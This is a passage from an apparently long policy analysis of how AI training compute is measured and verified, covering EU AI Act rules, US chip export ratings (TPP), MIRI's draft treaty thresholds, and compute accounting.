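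The formula of six operations per parameter per token covers adjusting the model but not generating the text it trains on. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if the algorithm trains once on every token the model writes, the total is eight and the formula counts 75% of it. If the algorithm uses only one attempt in ten, the model uses 20 operations to generate text for every six used to adjust it, and the formula, applied only to the tokens used for training, counts 23% of the total. Some methods also run a frozen copy of the model over each attempt for comparison, which adds two more operations per parameter per token. These ratios can't be calculated from the finished model's size or the amount of data in its training set.

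The annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name, but the attempts seem to fall under its rule on private synthetic data, which includes discarded samples. The annex excludes training the model that scores the attempts. It does not specify whether running that model counts, though it probably does under the general rule. The 10²³ threshold covers only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so a developer could make a fair case for leaving out the discarded attempts.

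Chip-hours are easier to record for this kind of work, since the developer only has to log when the chips were in use. DeepSeek reports that all of DeepSeek-V3's post-training, including reinforcement learning, took 5,000 H800-hours. That figure is enough to show that post-training added little to the total, because even at the H800's 8-bit peak, assuming it matches the H100's, the chips could have performed at most 3.6 × 10²² operations in that time, about 1% of the pre-training total.

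In a large training stage where the model generates text, utilisation can be far lower than in pre-training because the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. Utilisation also depends on how many attempts the chips process at once. A million H100-hours of 16-bit work is 3.6 × 10²³ operations at 10% utilisation and 1.4 × 10²⁴ at 40%. A developer who applied its pre-training utilisation to such a stage could overstate the total fourfold, and one who chose a conveniently low utilisation could understate it by as much.

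These details mattered little when post-training was 1% of total training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that it was about 20% for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek trained to reason at length before answering, a shift they say they would not have expected a year earlier. Most other companies have not published their split. If a developer used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, a declaration that covered only pre-training would omit half the total.

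### Precision and the American definitions

Under the Commission's rule, all operations count equally, whatever their floating-point format, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead counts operations in 16-bit equivalents.

President Biden's revoked Executive Order 14110, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use a threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". None of the three weights operations by bit length, so in effect they also count all formats equally. The EU Act's threshold is in floating-point operations only, and the Commission's equal-counting rule is about floating-point precision, so a developer who trained partly in INT8 could argue that those operations fall outside the total. A treaty can avoid this argument by counting integer operations too, as the American laws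 do.

The laws differ more on which stages count. The executive order referred only to the computing power used to train a model. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but, unlike the EU rules, does not mention synthetic data. In the 8-billion-parameter example above, the declared total could therefore be 7.2 × 10²³ operations in California and 1.5 × 10²⁴ in the EU.

### What the documentation adds

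EU developers have to record more than operations. The Act requires their technical documentation to cover the model's architecture, training process, data, training time, computational resources and energy consumption. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice includes a form for this documentation. Developers must give the documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request, and national authorities can ask the Office to obtain it for them. Companies that build products on the model get a separate document about its uses, technical requirements and training data. Developers of open-source models can be exempt from keeping this documentation, unless their model poses systemic risk.

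With the architecture, the number of tokens, the chip-hours and the energy, an official could compare several estimates of the same run. The comparison is less useful when the figures depend on one another, and energy is the least independent. The Act lets a developer who doesn't know the energy consumption estimate it from the computational resources used. An energy figure derived this way will agree with the compute figure even if both are wrong. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports compute as a metric partly because developers will have to track it anyway for "deriving energy consumption". According to LexisNexis, energy reporting was also among the items that the Commission moved down its list for 2026.

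Training time helps only if it comes with the number and type of chips, because a ninety-day run could use 1,000 accelerators or 100,000.

The guidelines let developers choose either method, but Erben and colleagues recommended that the Commission require both and investigate large disagreements. This would probably catch careless mistakes and large understatements, but the published runs suggest it would miss moderate understatements, because operations per hour differed almost threefold between honest records on the same generation of chip. The researchers also proposed looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Such performance is weaker evidence of an understatement, because a better algorithm or better data can also produce it.

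### Access to records

Inside the EU, the AI Office can do more than check that a developer's figures agree with one another. It gained its enforcement powers, including the power to fine, on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to developers three weeks later and has also opened a whistleblower tool. A company that wanted to report half its true token count would have to make its planning documents, chip bookings and training logs match the false number, and trust every engineer who knew the real one to keep quiet. It would risk a fine to avoid duties that cost far less than the training run. For deciding which developers have those duties, an estimate with a 30% margin of error is good enough, and operations are a reasonably verifiable unit.

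The same estimate is much weaker between rival states, because the government that declares the run may control the company, its records and the penalties for anyone who speaks out. As with the two 2024 models, inspectors could confirm the number of parameters but not the number of tokens, and would have no independent evidence of how many attempts the developer discarded. Erben and colleagues list external verifiability among the advantages of training compute, but conclude that comprehensive verification is probably only feasible to a limited extent without new legal frameworks or international agreements. Two of their proposals, records from cloud companies and a register of large computing clusters, would give inspectors evidence about chips and hours rather than operations.

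Estimated operations are the only one of the four candidate units that gives the same figure for the same run on any chip and in any number format, provided the parties agree on how to count attention, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. They would have to revisit those rules as training methods change, as the Commission expects to do with its own. Erben and colleagues warn that each definition gives developers a reason to design around it.

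The margin for an honest estimate is a factor of 1.3, and clear rules on stages would remove most of the larger differences in the table. It is harder to say how far a dishonest state could understate its total, because nothing in the estimate itself limits false inputs. Inspectors could catch an understated token count only with outside evidence, such as a count of the chips and the hours they ran.

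## US export controls and the rating of chips by speed and precision

A count of chips and hours is of little use unless the inspector also knows how much computing each chip can do. The US government has needed a way to rate chips since October 2022, when it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China and had to decide which ones were too powerful. It now uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), which a treaty could also use to convert hours on different chips into a common unit.

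### The formula

The full definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulates (one multiplication and one addition), in trillions per second. Manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed on the chip's data sheet. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies.

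If a chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts. The formula ignores the doubled speed that makers often advertise for "sparse" data, in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. It also adds up all the processing units on the chip, which matters because Nvidia's recent accelerators combine two pieces of silicon (dies) in one package. Packaging two dies as one accelerator halves the accelerator-hours for the same work but doesn't change the total rating.

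Nvidia's A100, from 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 624 trillion in INT8. Both give a TPP of 4,992, because 312 × 16 equals 624 × 8. In FP32 the A100 performs 19.5 trillion, which gives a TPP of 624, too low to affect the rating. The H100 performs 990 trillion in FP16, which gives a TPP of 15,840.

Halving the bit length leaves the rating unchanged only if the speed doubles. On the A100, speed doubles from FP16 to INT8 but rises sixteenfold from FP32 to FP16, because Nvidia built special circuits for 16-bit matrix arithmetic. The FP16 rating is therefore eight times the FP32 rating.

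Short number formats inflated an earlier US rating for whole computers, and a notice in the Federal Register (2006) replaced it with one based on 64-bit arithmetic. A 64-bit rating would fail for AI chips, because their 64-bit speed is a poor guide to their speed in shorter formats. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that AMD's top chip of 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's in 64-bit arithmetic but only 12% faster in FP16. Nvidia had apparently used the space on its chip for shorter formats instead.

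### Chips with 4-bit arithmetic

Nvidia added FP4 arithmetic in 2024 with the B200. The company advertised a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on its P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this comparison mixes number formats. The P100 figure is for FP16, while the B200 figure is for FP4 with sparse data. Without sparsity, the B200's speed is 10,000 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of 40,000. The P100's TPP is 304, so the gain in TPP is about 130-fold.

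If FP4 is four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on the B200, as Nvidia claims for its GB200 systems, both formats give the same rating. On the newer B300, FP4 gives a higher rating. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the B300's TPP at 3.54 times that of the H200, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. The B300's TPP is therefore about 56,000, which corresponds to 14,000 trillion FP4 operations per second. Nvidia claims that FP4 is up to six times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on this generation. At six times, the 16-bit speed would be about 2,300 trillion operations per second. That speed alone would give the B300 a TPP of about 37,000, so its FP4 circuits raise the rating by about half.

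| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed (trillion per second) | FP4 speed (trillion per second) | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | None | 2,000 | 0.13 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | None | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | None | 15,840 | 1 |
| B200 | 2024 | About 2,500 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| B300 | 2025 | About 2,300 | 14,000 | 56,000 | 3.5 |

The 16-bit speeds of the last two chips are approximate, calculated from Nvidia's claimed ratios. Nvidia also sells these chips in slightly faster and slower versions.

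An unweighted accelerator-hour is therefore a poor long-term measure. By rating, an hour on a B300 equals 28 hours on a V100. In the three years from the H100 to the B300, peak speed rose by a factor of about 2.4 for a developer who stayed with 16-bit numbers, and by 14 for one who switched to FP4. At 40% utilisation, a limit of 7 million accelerator-hours would allow 10²⁵ operations on H100s in 16-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10²⁶ on B300s in FP4. Real training would probably gain less, as DeepSeek's FP8 run did.

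The drift will probably continue, although perhaps more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. They doubt this pace will last, partly because number formats can't keep getting shorter, but Nvidia has already announced faster chips.

### The rating-weighted hour

Multiplying each accelerator-hour by the chip's TPP removes much of this drift. Dividing by the H100's rating makes the result easier to read:

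H100-equivalent-hours = accelerator-hours × TPP ÷ 15,840

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, on the website If Anyone Builds It, already rates chip clusters in H100-equivalents but does not multiply them by hours.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. If utilisation were the same and each chip performed as well as its rating implies, the run would have taken about 240 million chip-hours on V100s or 8.7 million on B300s. All three figures are equivalent to 30.84 million H100-equivalent-hours.

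The conversion is less accurate when a chip isn't working in the format that sets its rating. A B300 counts as 3.5 H100s but is only about 2.4 times as fast as one in 16-bit arithmetic, the format Meta used. If Meta had trained on B300s, the weighted total would have been 46 million hours, which is 50% too high.

Short formats cause a larger error in the other direction. TPP counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, so a limit in H100-equivalent-hours is in effect a limit on operations multiplied by their length in bits. Seven million H100-equivalent-hours at 40% utilisation allow 10²⁵ operations in FP16 but 4 × 10²⁵ in FP4. This discount would be fair if a 4-bit operation contributed only a quarter as much to training as a 16-bit one. But Nvidia's FP4 recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra suggests that it can contribute much more, and the European Commission counts the two equally.

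At equal utilisation, a B300 performs 2.4 to 14 times as many operations per unweighted hour as an H100 training in 16-bit, depending on the number format the B300 uses. Per rating-weighted hour, it performs 0.67 to 4 times as many. The parties could narrow the range further by giving each number format its own weight, but an inspector would then need to know which formats a run used. Rating-weighted hours are attractive because they require only the type of chip and the time in use.

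### Chips designed around the thresholds

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both a rating of at least 4,800, which the A100 exceeds by 4%, and a transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, these were basically the A100 and H100 with slower links, and the H800 also had lower 64-bit performance. DeepSeek used only a small part of each H800 for communication, and it would have needed some of that on H100s too, so the slower links don't seem to have hindered it much.

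A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the condition on links because it had learned that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule covered the A800 and H800. It also replaced an earlier measure, "bits x TOPS", with the TPP formula after companies complained that there were several ways to calculate the old measure.

The bureau also anticipated that buyers could combine three chips rated at 1,600 to match one rated at 4,800. The 2023 rule therefore added *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. A data-centre chip rated as low as 1,600 fell under the strictest controls if its density was at least 5.92. Milder controls applied to data-centre chips rated at 2,400 or more with a density of at least 1.6, and to those rated at 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2.

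Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fits just below these lower thresholds. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the B300's TPP is 23.6 times the H20's, which puts the H20's at about 2,370. If the H20's die is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, its density is 2.9. A large die with little active arithmetic has a low density, so large, slow chips can pass a test meant to restrict small, fast ones.

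The H20 has only 15% of the H100's rating, but in April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it and for any chip that matched its "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to a securities filing (NVIDIA, 2025). TPP includes neither memory bandwidth nor interconnect bandwidth. AMD's MI308 fell under the same controls (Fortune, 2025). The requirement left Nvidia with stock it could not easily sell, and the company recorded a charge of $4.5 billion in its quarterly results (NVIDIA, 2025). In late July, the US signalled that it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce with China (Fortune, 2025).

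### The January 2026 terms

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip and AMD its MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), replaces a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the US to users in China and Macau. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

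Several conditions make it harder to design a chip around the thresholds. The rule covers only chips that were on sale in the US when the bureau published it, so a new Nvidia chip rated at 20,900 wouldn't qualify. Applicants must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. All traffic between the chip and its memory must count as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, wherever the memory is. The exporter must declare both figures, although only memory bandwidth has a ceiling.

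An independent laboratory in the US must also test samples from every shipment and confirm the TPP, the memory capacity and both bandwidths. The export rules otherwise assume the highest speed the maker advertises. The test is useful because similar-looking chips can have different ratings. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's full H100-generation die has 18,432 ordinary arithmetic cores, but the products they studied use either 16,896 or 14,592. An inspector who identified the die would still need a reliable product record or a speed test to know the rating.

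The rule also caps the total TPP of a product exported to China at half the total TPP of the same product shipped to US customers. Since every unit of a product has the same rating, this is equivalent to counting chips. The cap is still a legal precedent for adding up ratings, but it measures the capacity sold rather than how long anyone uses it.

### What a treaty's rating would leave out

Export thresholds reward chipmakers for designing chips that fall just below them. A chip rated at 2,370 can be legal to sell when one rated at 2,400 is not. Rating-weighted hours have no such cut-off, since an hour on a chip rated 1% lower counts for 1% less. A state that designs its own chips would still benefit from improving whatever the rating doesn't measure.

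Memory speed often limits text generation during reinforcement learning more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 reportedly moves about 4 terabytes per second to and from memory, compared with 3.35 for the H100. If memory speed were the only constraint, an H20 would generate text about 20% faster than an H100 but count as 0.15 of one, so the weighted hours would understate the H20's work by a factor of eight.

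Over time, the same omission can make the limit stricter. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the ratio of FP16 speed to memory bandwidth in each year's best Nvidia chips grew by 30% a year. If that continued for five years, an H100-equivalent-hour on the newest chips would yield only about a quarter as much memory-limited work as it does today. A party with newer chips could fairly complain that the unit overstated how much of this work it had done.

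Adding memory and interconnect to the rating would reduce both problems, but someone would have to decide how much weight to give each one. The right weights differ between pre-training and text generation, and a state would probably prefer weights that favoured its own chips.

A treaty could instead keep the arithmetic rating but use it only to calculate the maximum number of operations. One H100-equivalent-hour can contain at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in FP16, or 1.4 × 10¹⁹ in FP4. Better memory and links can bring a chip closer to its maximum but can't raise it, provided the rating is correct and covers every format the chip can use. Pre-training typically runs at 40% utilisation, so redesigning a chip for better memory could multiply its operations per weighted hour by at most 2.5. The treaty could allow for that factor by setting a lower limit. This lower limit would be stricter on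 honest developers, who would have to plan as if their chips always ran at full utilisation.

Any rating would also need updating. Counting the restrictions on memory chips added in 2024, the US changed its metrics or thresholds about once a year between 2022 and early 2026. It could do this alone and at short notice. Under a treaty, the state whose chips had just avoided the limits through a gap in the rating would have to agree to close it.

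## The MIRI draft agreement and a limit in 16-bit-equivalent operations

A treaty could also set its limit in operations and use chip ratings only to decide which sites inspectors must watch. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, took this approach in a draft released in November 2025. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and a council, initially just those two countries, could veto its decisions. The team doesn't expect governments to adopt the text soon and describes its numbers as best guesses.

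### Three thresholds and a cluster size

The draft requires advance approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² operations and prohibits runs above 10²⁴. By the six-operation formula, Llama 3.1 405B used about 38 times the upper limit and DeepSeek-V3 more than three times. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 15 trillion tokens would take about 72% of the upper limit, so it would be allowed with approval and monitoring.

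The draft sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations for post-training, which it defines as any training run after a model's pre-training, plus any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. The second part matters because, by the team's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many of these are public, so a treaty can't stop people using them, but it can prohibit large modifications. For Llama 3.1 405B, the ceiling would allow training on about 41 billion more tokens, or 0.3% of the number Meta used to train it.

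The draft also requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. It compares different chips by their total processing performance (TPP), the rating used in US export controls. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on a task together. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are therefore exactly at the limit.

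These figures are the same as those in the earlier treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It, except that the H100's speed has been corrected from 990 to 989 trillion operations per second. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats them. The latest revision expands the definition of a cluster to include any set of chips with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. The team added this to make it harder to spread a prohibited run over many small sites.

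The new memory limit also closes part of the gap that arithmetic ratings leave. Under the arithmetic limit alone, an owner could keep 106 of Nvidia's H20 chips without monitoring. The memory limit reduces that to 13, assuming the usual 96 gigabytes per chip. For the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed but 141 gigabytes of memory, the number falls from 16 to 9. The draft still has no limit on memory speed.

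### Counting across number formats

Article II of the draft counts a run's operations in two ways, as the equivalent number of FP16 operations and as the total number in whatever format the developer used. The higher figure is the one that applies. If "equivalent" means in proportion to bit length, the rule for a run in a single format is:

counted operations = operations performed × the larger of 1 and (bit length ÷ 16)

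The table applies this to a run of 10²⁴ operations.

| Format | FP16-equivalent | Total in the format used | Counted | Most that a legal run can perform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 2.5 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| FP8 | 5 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| FP16 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| FP32 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ |

A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers therefore saves chip time but can't perform any more operations. A limit in FP16-equivalents alone would have allowed 2 × 10²⁴ operations in FP8 and 4 × 10²⁴ in FP4, because it would count each FP8 operation as half an operation and each FP4 operation as a quarter, as rating-weighted hours do. The draft's rule gives the same count as the European Commission's, which treats all formats equally, except that it is stricter for formats longer than 16 bits.

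The draft doesn't define "equivalent", which could also reasonably mean taking the same time on a chip. Nvidia's A100 is 16 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, so on that reading 10²⁴ operations in FP32 would count as 1.6 × 10²⁵ in FP16. The choice doesn't affect FP8 or FP4, because the unconverted total is higher on either reading. It matters only for 32-bit work, which is now a small part of most large runs.

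But a small part of a run can determine whether it is legal. Suppose a developer performs 10²⁴ operations, nine-tenths in FP8 and the rest in FP32. Measured over the whole run, the FP16-equivalent is 6.5 × 10²³, which is lower than the plain total, so the plain total applies and the run is just within the limit. If inspectors apply the rule to each operation separately, the FP32 tenth counts double and the total is 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit. The wording seems to favour the first method, but doesn't rule out the second.

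A similar problem arises within a single multiplication step, because AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits. The draft's chip rating avoids this by using the length of the numbers being multiplied, but its rule for counting operations doesn't specify which length to use. If each 32-bit addition counted as two 16-bit operations, an ordinary 16-bit training run would count as 50% larger than its developer expected.

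The rule also counts operations "done", which could mean hardware operations rather than model operations. *Scaling with Collapse* puts the training run for the 8-billion-parameter Llama at 9.46 × 10²³ operations, just under the limit. If its developer had recomputed the whole prediction step, the chips would have executed 1.26 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the limit.

The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and large searches for good training settings, some of which the EU guidelines would exclude as experiments. It doesn't mention synthetic data generation, which the EU usually counts. The limits apply to each run, and the definition doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same model add up, as they do under the EU rules. The draft leaves many details to annexes that negotiators would write, and these questions could go there. They would need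 answers before the first declaration, because otherwise two honest parties' counts for the same run could differ by a third or more, and they could disagree about whether it was legal.

### Why 16 chips go with 10²⁴ operations

The two kinds of limit are related because a cluster's speed determines how long it takes to reach a given total. Sixteen H100s at 50% utilisation perform about 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in FP16, so they would take 15 days to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴. In FP8 both times halve, to 7.3 days and two years. Scher and colleagues use these FP8 figures and call the assumptions behind them "realistic but optimistic". If the cluster ran at 17% of its 8-bit peak, the utilisation DeepSeek achieved, 10²⁴ operations would take almost six years.

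The capacity limit means that inspectors don't have to count operations at every small site. An owner of 16 H100s could break the law on training, but only by running them almost continuously for years, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* suggests that such a long run might be detected. The operations limit is necessary because the draft allows large data centres to stay open to run existing models for users. With a limit on chips alone, the agreement would have to either close these data centres or leave their use unrestricted.

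The next table shows how quickly the protection disappears as a cluster grows. The times are for H100s at 50% utilisation, and the last column gives the team's opinion of how hard it is to find a data centre of that size.

| H100s | Time to 10²², FP16 | Time to 10²⁴, FP16 | Time to 10²⁴, FP8 | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | 2 years | May be quite difficult |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 234 days | 117 days | May become quite difficult below this size |
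| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 56 hours | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |

The weak point is in the middle of the table, where a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run in two or three weeks, and the team isn't sure that anyone would find it. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, so the calculation for 16 chips describes what an owner who obeys the law or fears inspection could do, not the most that a state hiding chips could do. The capacity limit doesn't constrain declared sites, because 10,000 H100s could complete the run in less than three days.

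Shorter number formats also weaken the connection between the capacity limit and the operations limit. The capacity limit uses TPP, which counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, while the operations limit counts it in full. At 50% utilisation, a cluster rated at 16 H100-equivalents, made of chips that run FP4 four times as fast as FP16, would reach 10²⁴ operations in one year instead of four, with no change to the numbers in the agreement. Actual gains would probably be smaller. The parties could correct for this by basing the capacity limit on a chip's speed in its fastest format, without weighting for bit length.

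### What declarants report and what inspectors can test

Anyone planning a run above 10²² operations must give the technical body the training code, the training data and an estimate of the operations before starting. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause. Inspectors can't take away data or storage devices.

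This is much stricter than the earlier treaty text in *If Anyone Builds It*. Under Article IV of that text, a developer reported the code and the estimate and gave officials supervised access to the data. If the international authority did not respond within 30 days, that counted as approval.

The code and data are the best evidence for the declared number. With both, an inspector can work out the model's size, the number of tokens, how often each is used and the number format, then calculate the operations independently. For reinforcement learning, the code would also show how many attempts the model makes at each problem, but the length of those attempts isn't known in advance.

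However, this evidence describes a plan, so an inspector still has to establish that the developer ran the approved code on the approved data and then stopped. The draft allows the technical body to have parts of the declared work rerun, as Scher and Thiergart also propose. This check comes closest to testing the declared number of operations directly. If the rerun part produces the same model that the developer handed over, the declared operations for that part are probably right.

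Article VII also lists cameras, on-site inspectors and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. These can show that chips were in use, or that they were exchanging data in a way typical of training, but none gives a number of operations without a conversion. The article also mentions mechanisms inside the chip, some of which could count operations, but the draft doesn't require a counter or describe how one would work.

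Each party must submit a register of its chips, giving their location, type, quantity, links and, where available, serial numbers, and must update it at least every 90 days. The register, combined with the time the chips were in use, gives an upper limit on the computation a site could have done, declared or not. Article IV does not require reports to include chip-hours for the individual run, which would have been an easy second check on the estimate, but the technical body can request them as additional documentation.

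Some of the restrictions the draft permits would make the ceiling more useful. The technical body may cap how fast chips run. If it held a site of 10,000 H100s to a tenth of their 16-bit peak, a run of 10²⁴ operations would take at least 12 days and would be harder to fit between inspections. The body may also restrict number formats. The stated aim, also given in Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It*, is to distinguish AI work from other computing. Limiting a site to one format would also leave utilisation as the inspector's only unknown when converting chip-hours to operations.

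If the technical body can't get enough assurance by any of these means, the operator must switch the chips off. This rule puts the burden of proof on the declarant, so an inspector who can't confirm a declared number of operations doesn't have to prove it false. But a commercial data centre could lose its income because a measurement was ambiguous, which would give its government good reason to contest the method.

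Article IV sets no margin of error for the estimate. If it used the EU's 30% allowance, a run declared just under the limit could exceed it, and the parties would have to decide whether that was a breach or an honest mistake. Inspectors on site could avoid the question by stopping the run when it reached the approved number of steps.

### Why the thresholds are so low

MIRI says nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence. Developers can use small experiments to forecast a larger model's prediction error, but they can't reliably forecast abilities such as doing AI research. The forecasts also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI therefore based its limit on existing models that it considers safe. It chose 10²⁴ operations, somewhat fewer than were used to train models that were close to the frontier in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴)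 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).

The lower threshold is 10²² operations because models trained with that much compute have seemed harmless so far, and a hobbyist is unlikely to exceed it by accident. The cluster limit is also meant to avoid affecting hobbyists. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many.

The gap between 10²⁴ and the frontier is partly an allowance for better algorithms. MIRI cites research by Ho and colleagues finding that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. It believes newer data, unpublished when it wrote, show a faster decline. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect after one to two years. If the requirement falls threefold each year, a run of 10²⁴ operations after two years would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today, which is already more than either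 of the two reference models used.

Over longer periods, progress at this rate would make any fixed limit ineffective. To hold capability constant, the prohibition threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations, the threshold for monitoring, in a little over four years. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink just as fast, from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. After that, monitoring would have to extend to ordinary gaming computers, which the team regards as possibly infeasible and certainly undesirable.

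Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

Changing the unit wouldn't solve the problem of more efficient training, so the draft bans or controls research on it. The list of approved methods extends the ban to monitored runs, since code with an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of illegal research. Nobody checks the code of runs below 10²² operations. MIRI acknowledges the risk that illicit research could advance far enough to make such small runs dangerous.

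The draft also lets the head of the technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days, after which the council must agree. Each council member has a veto, so a country that was ahead in algorithms could block a permanent cut. That may be the hardest part of the scheme to negotiate, because the limit works as intended only if the parties either stop algorithmic progress or keep agreeing to lower it.

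### Objections to the numbers and to the measure

In online discussion of the draft, one reader argued that the cluster limit was too strict. The largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years in FP16 at 50% utilisation. Since those runs hadn't caused a catastrophe, the reader proposed allowing 64 H100s, which would need about 50 years to match them even if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

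A member of the team replied that the disagreement was mostly about the target. The draft tries to keep people below 10²⁴ operations rather than below the frontier, and 64 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in a year, or in six months using FP8. The reader allowed for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, but at a factor of three a year that takes just over two years, so the 50 years depend on the research ban working.

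Another critic pointed out that the thresholds are far below those in existing law. The prohibition starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's for a frontier model, so governments may dismiss it as extreme. The team answered that it had concentrated on safety rather than political feasibility. The comparison is somewhat misleading, because neither the EU nor California prohibits any training run because of its size.

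A third commenter made nearly the opposite complaint, arguing that if 10²⁰ operations were enough to create dangerous AI, no limit on training could be enforced and the plan should not depend on one. One H100 could perform that many operations in little more than a day at its 16-bit peak. The draft's only real answer is its controls on research, and the team acknowledges that the agreement would not be robust to a new kind of AI that needed far less computing.

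The broader objection is that operations are a poor proxy for danger. MIRI accepts much of this, citing the researcher Sara Hooker among others. With good data and algorithms, a smaller training run can produce a better model than a larger one, and the effects of post-training and of extra computing when a model is used are less well understood than those of pre-training. MIRI argues that a limit on capabilities would come too late, because developers learn what a model can do only after training it, whereas they can calculate operations beforehand. The proxy should also improve under the agreement, since the research ban would remove much of the variation in algorithms.

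That defence is reasonable for training, but it doesn't cover inference. A model trained before the agreement can become more capable by reasoning for longer about each problem, and the draft sets no limit on that. Scher and colleagues describe such models as an early sign that large training runs may matter less in future. They argue for acting before any existing model is dangerous to run, because governments would otherwise have to control inference as well, with more intrusive inspections.

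## Accelerator-hour accounting and declared work checked against chip time

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has inspectors continuously verify the total chip use at every declared site, but it doesn't specify how they would use that total to establish that nobody trained a prohibited model. The main proposal for this step is compute accounting, in which inspectors compare the operator's declared jobs with the hours its chips were in use and check that too few unaccounted-for hours remain for a prohibited run.

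### From sampling chips to accounting for every hour

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an early version of the idea, in which training is monitored through the chips. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in that chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model, and inspectors would check that a transcript accounted for each snapshot. Governments would maintain a directory of who owns each chip. The system could enforce rules such as a cap on the total chip-hours used to train a model.

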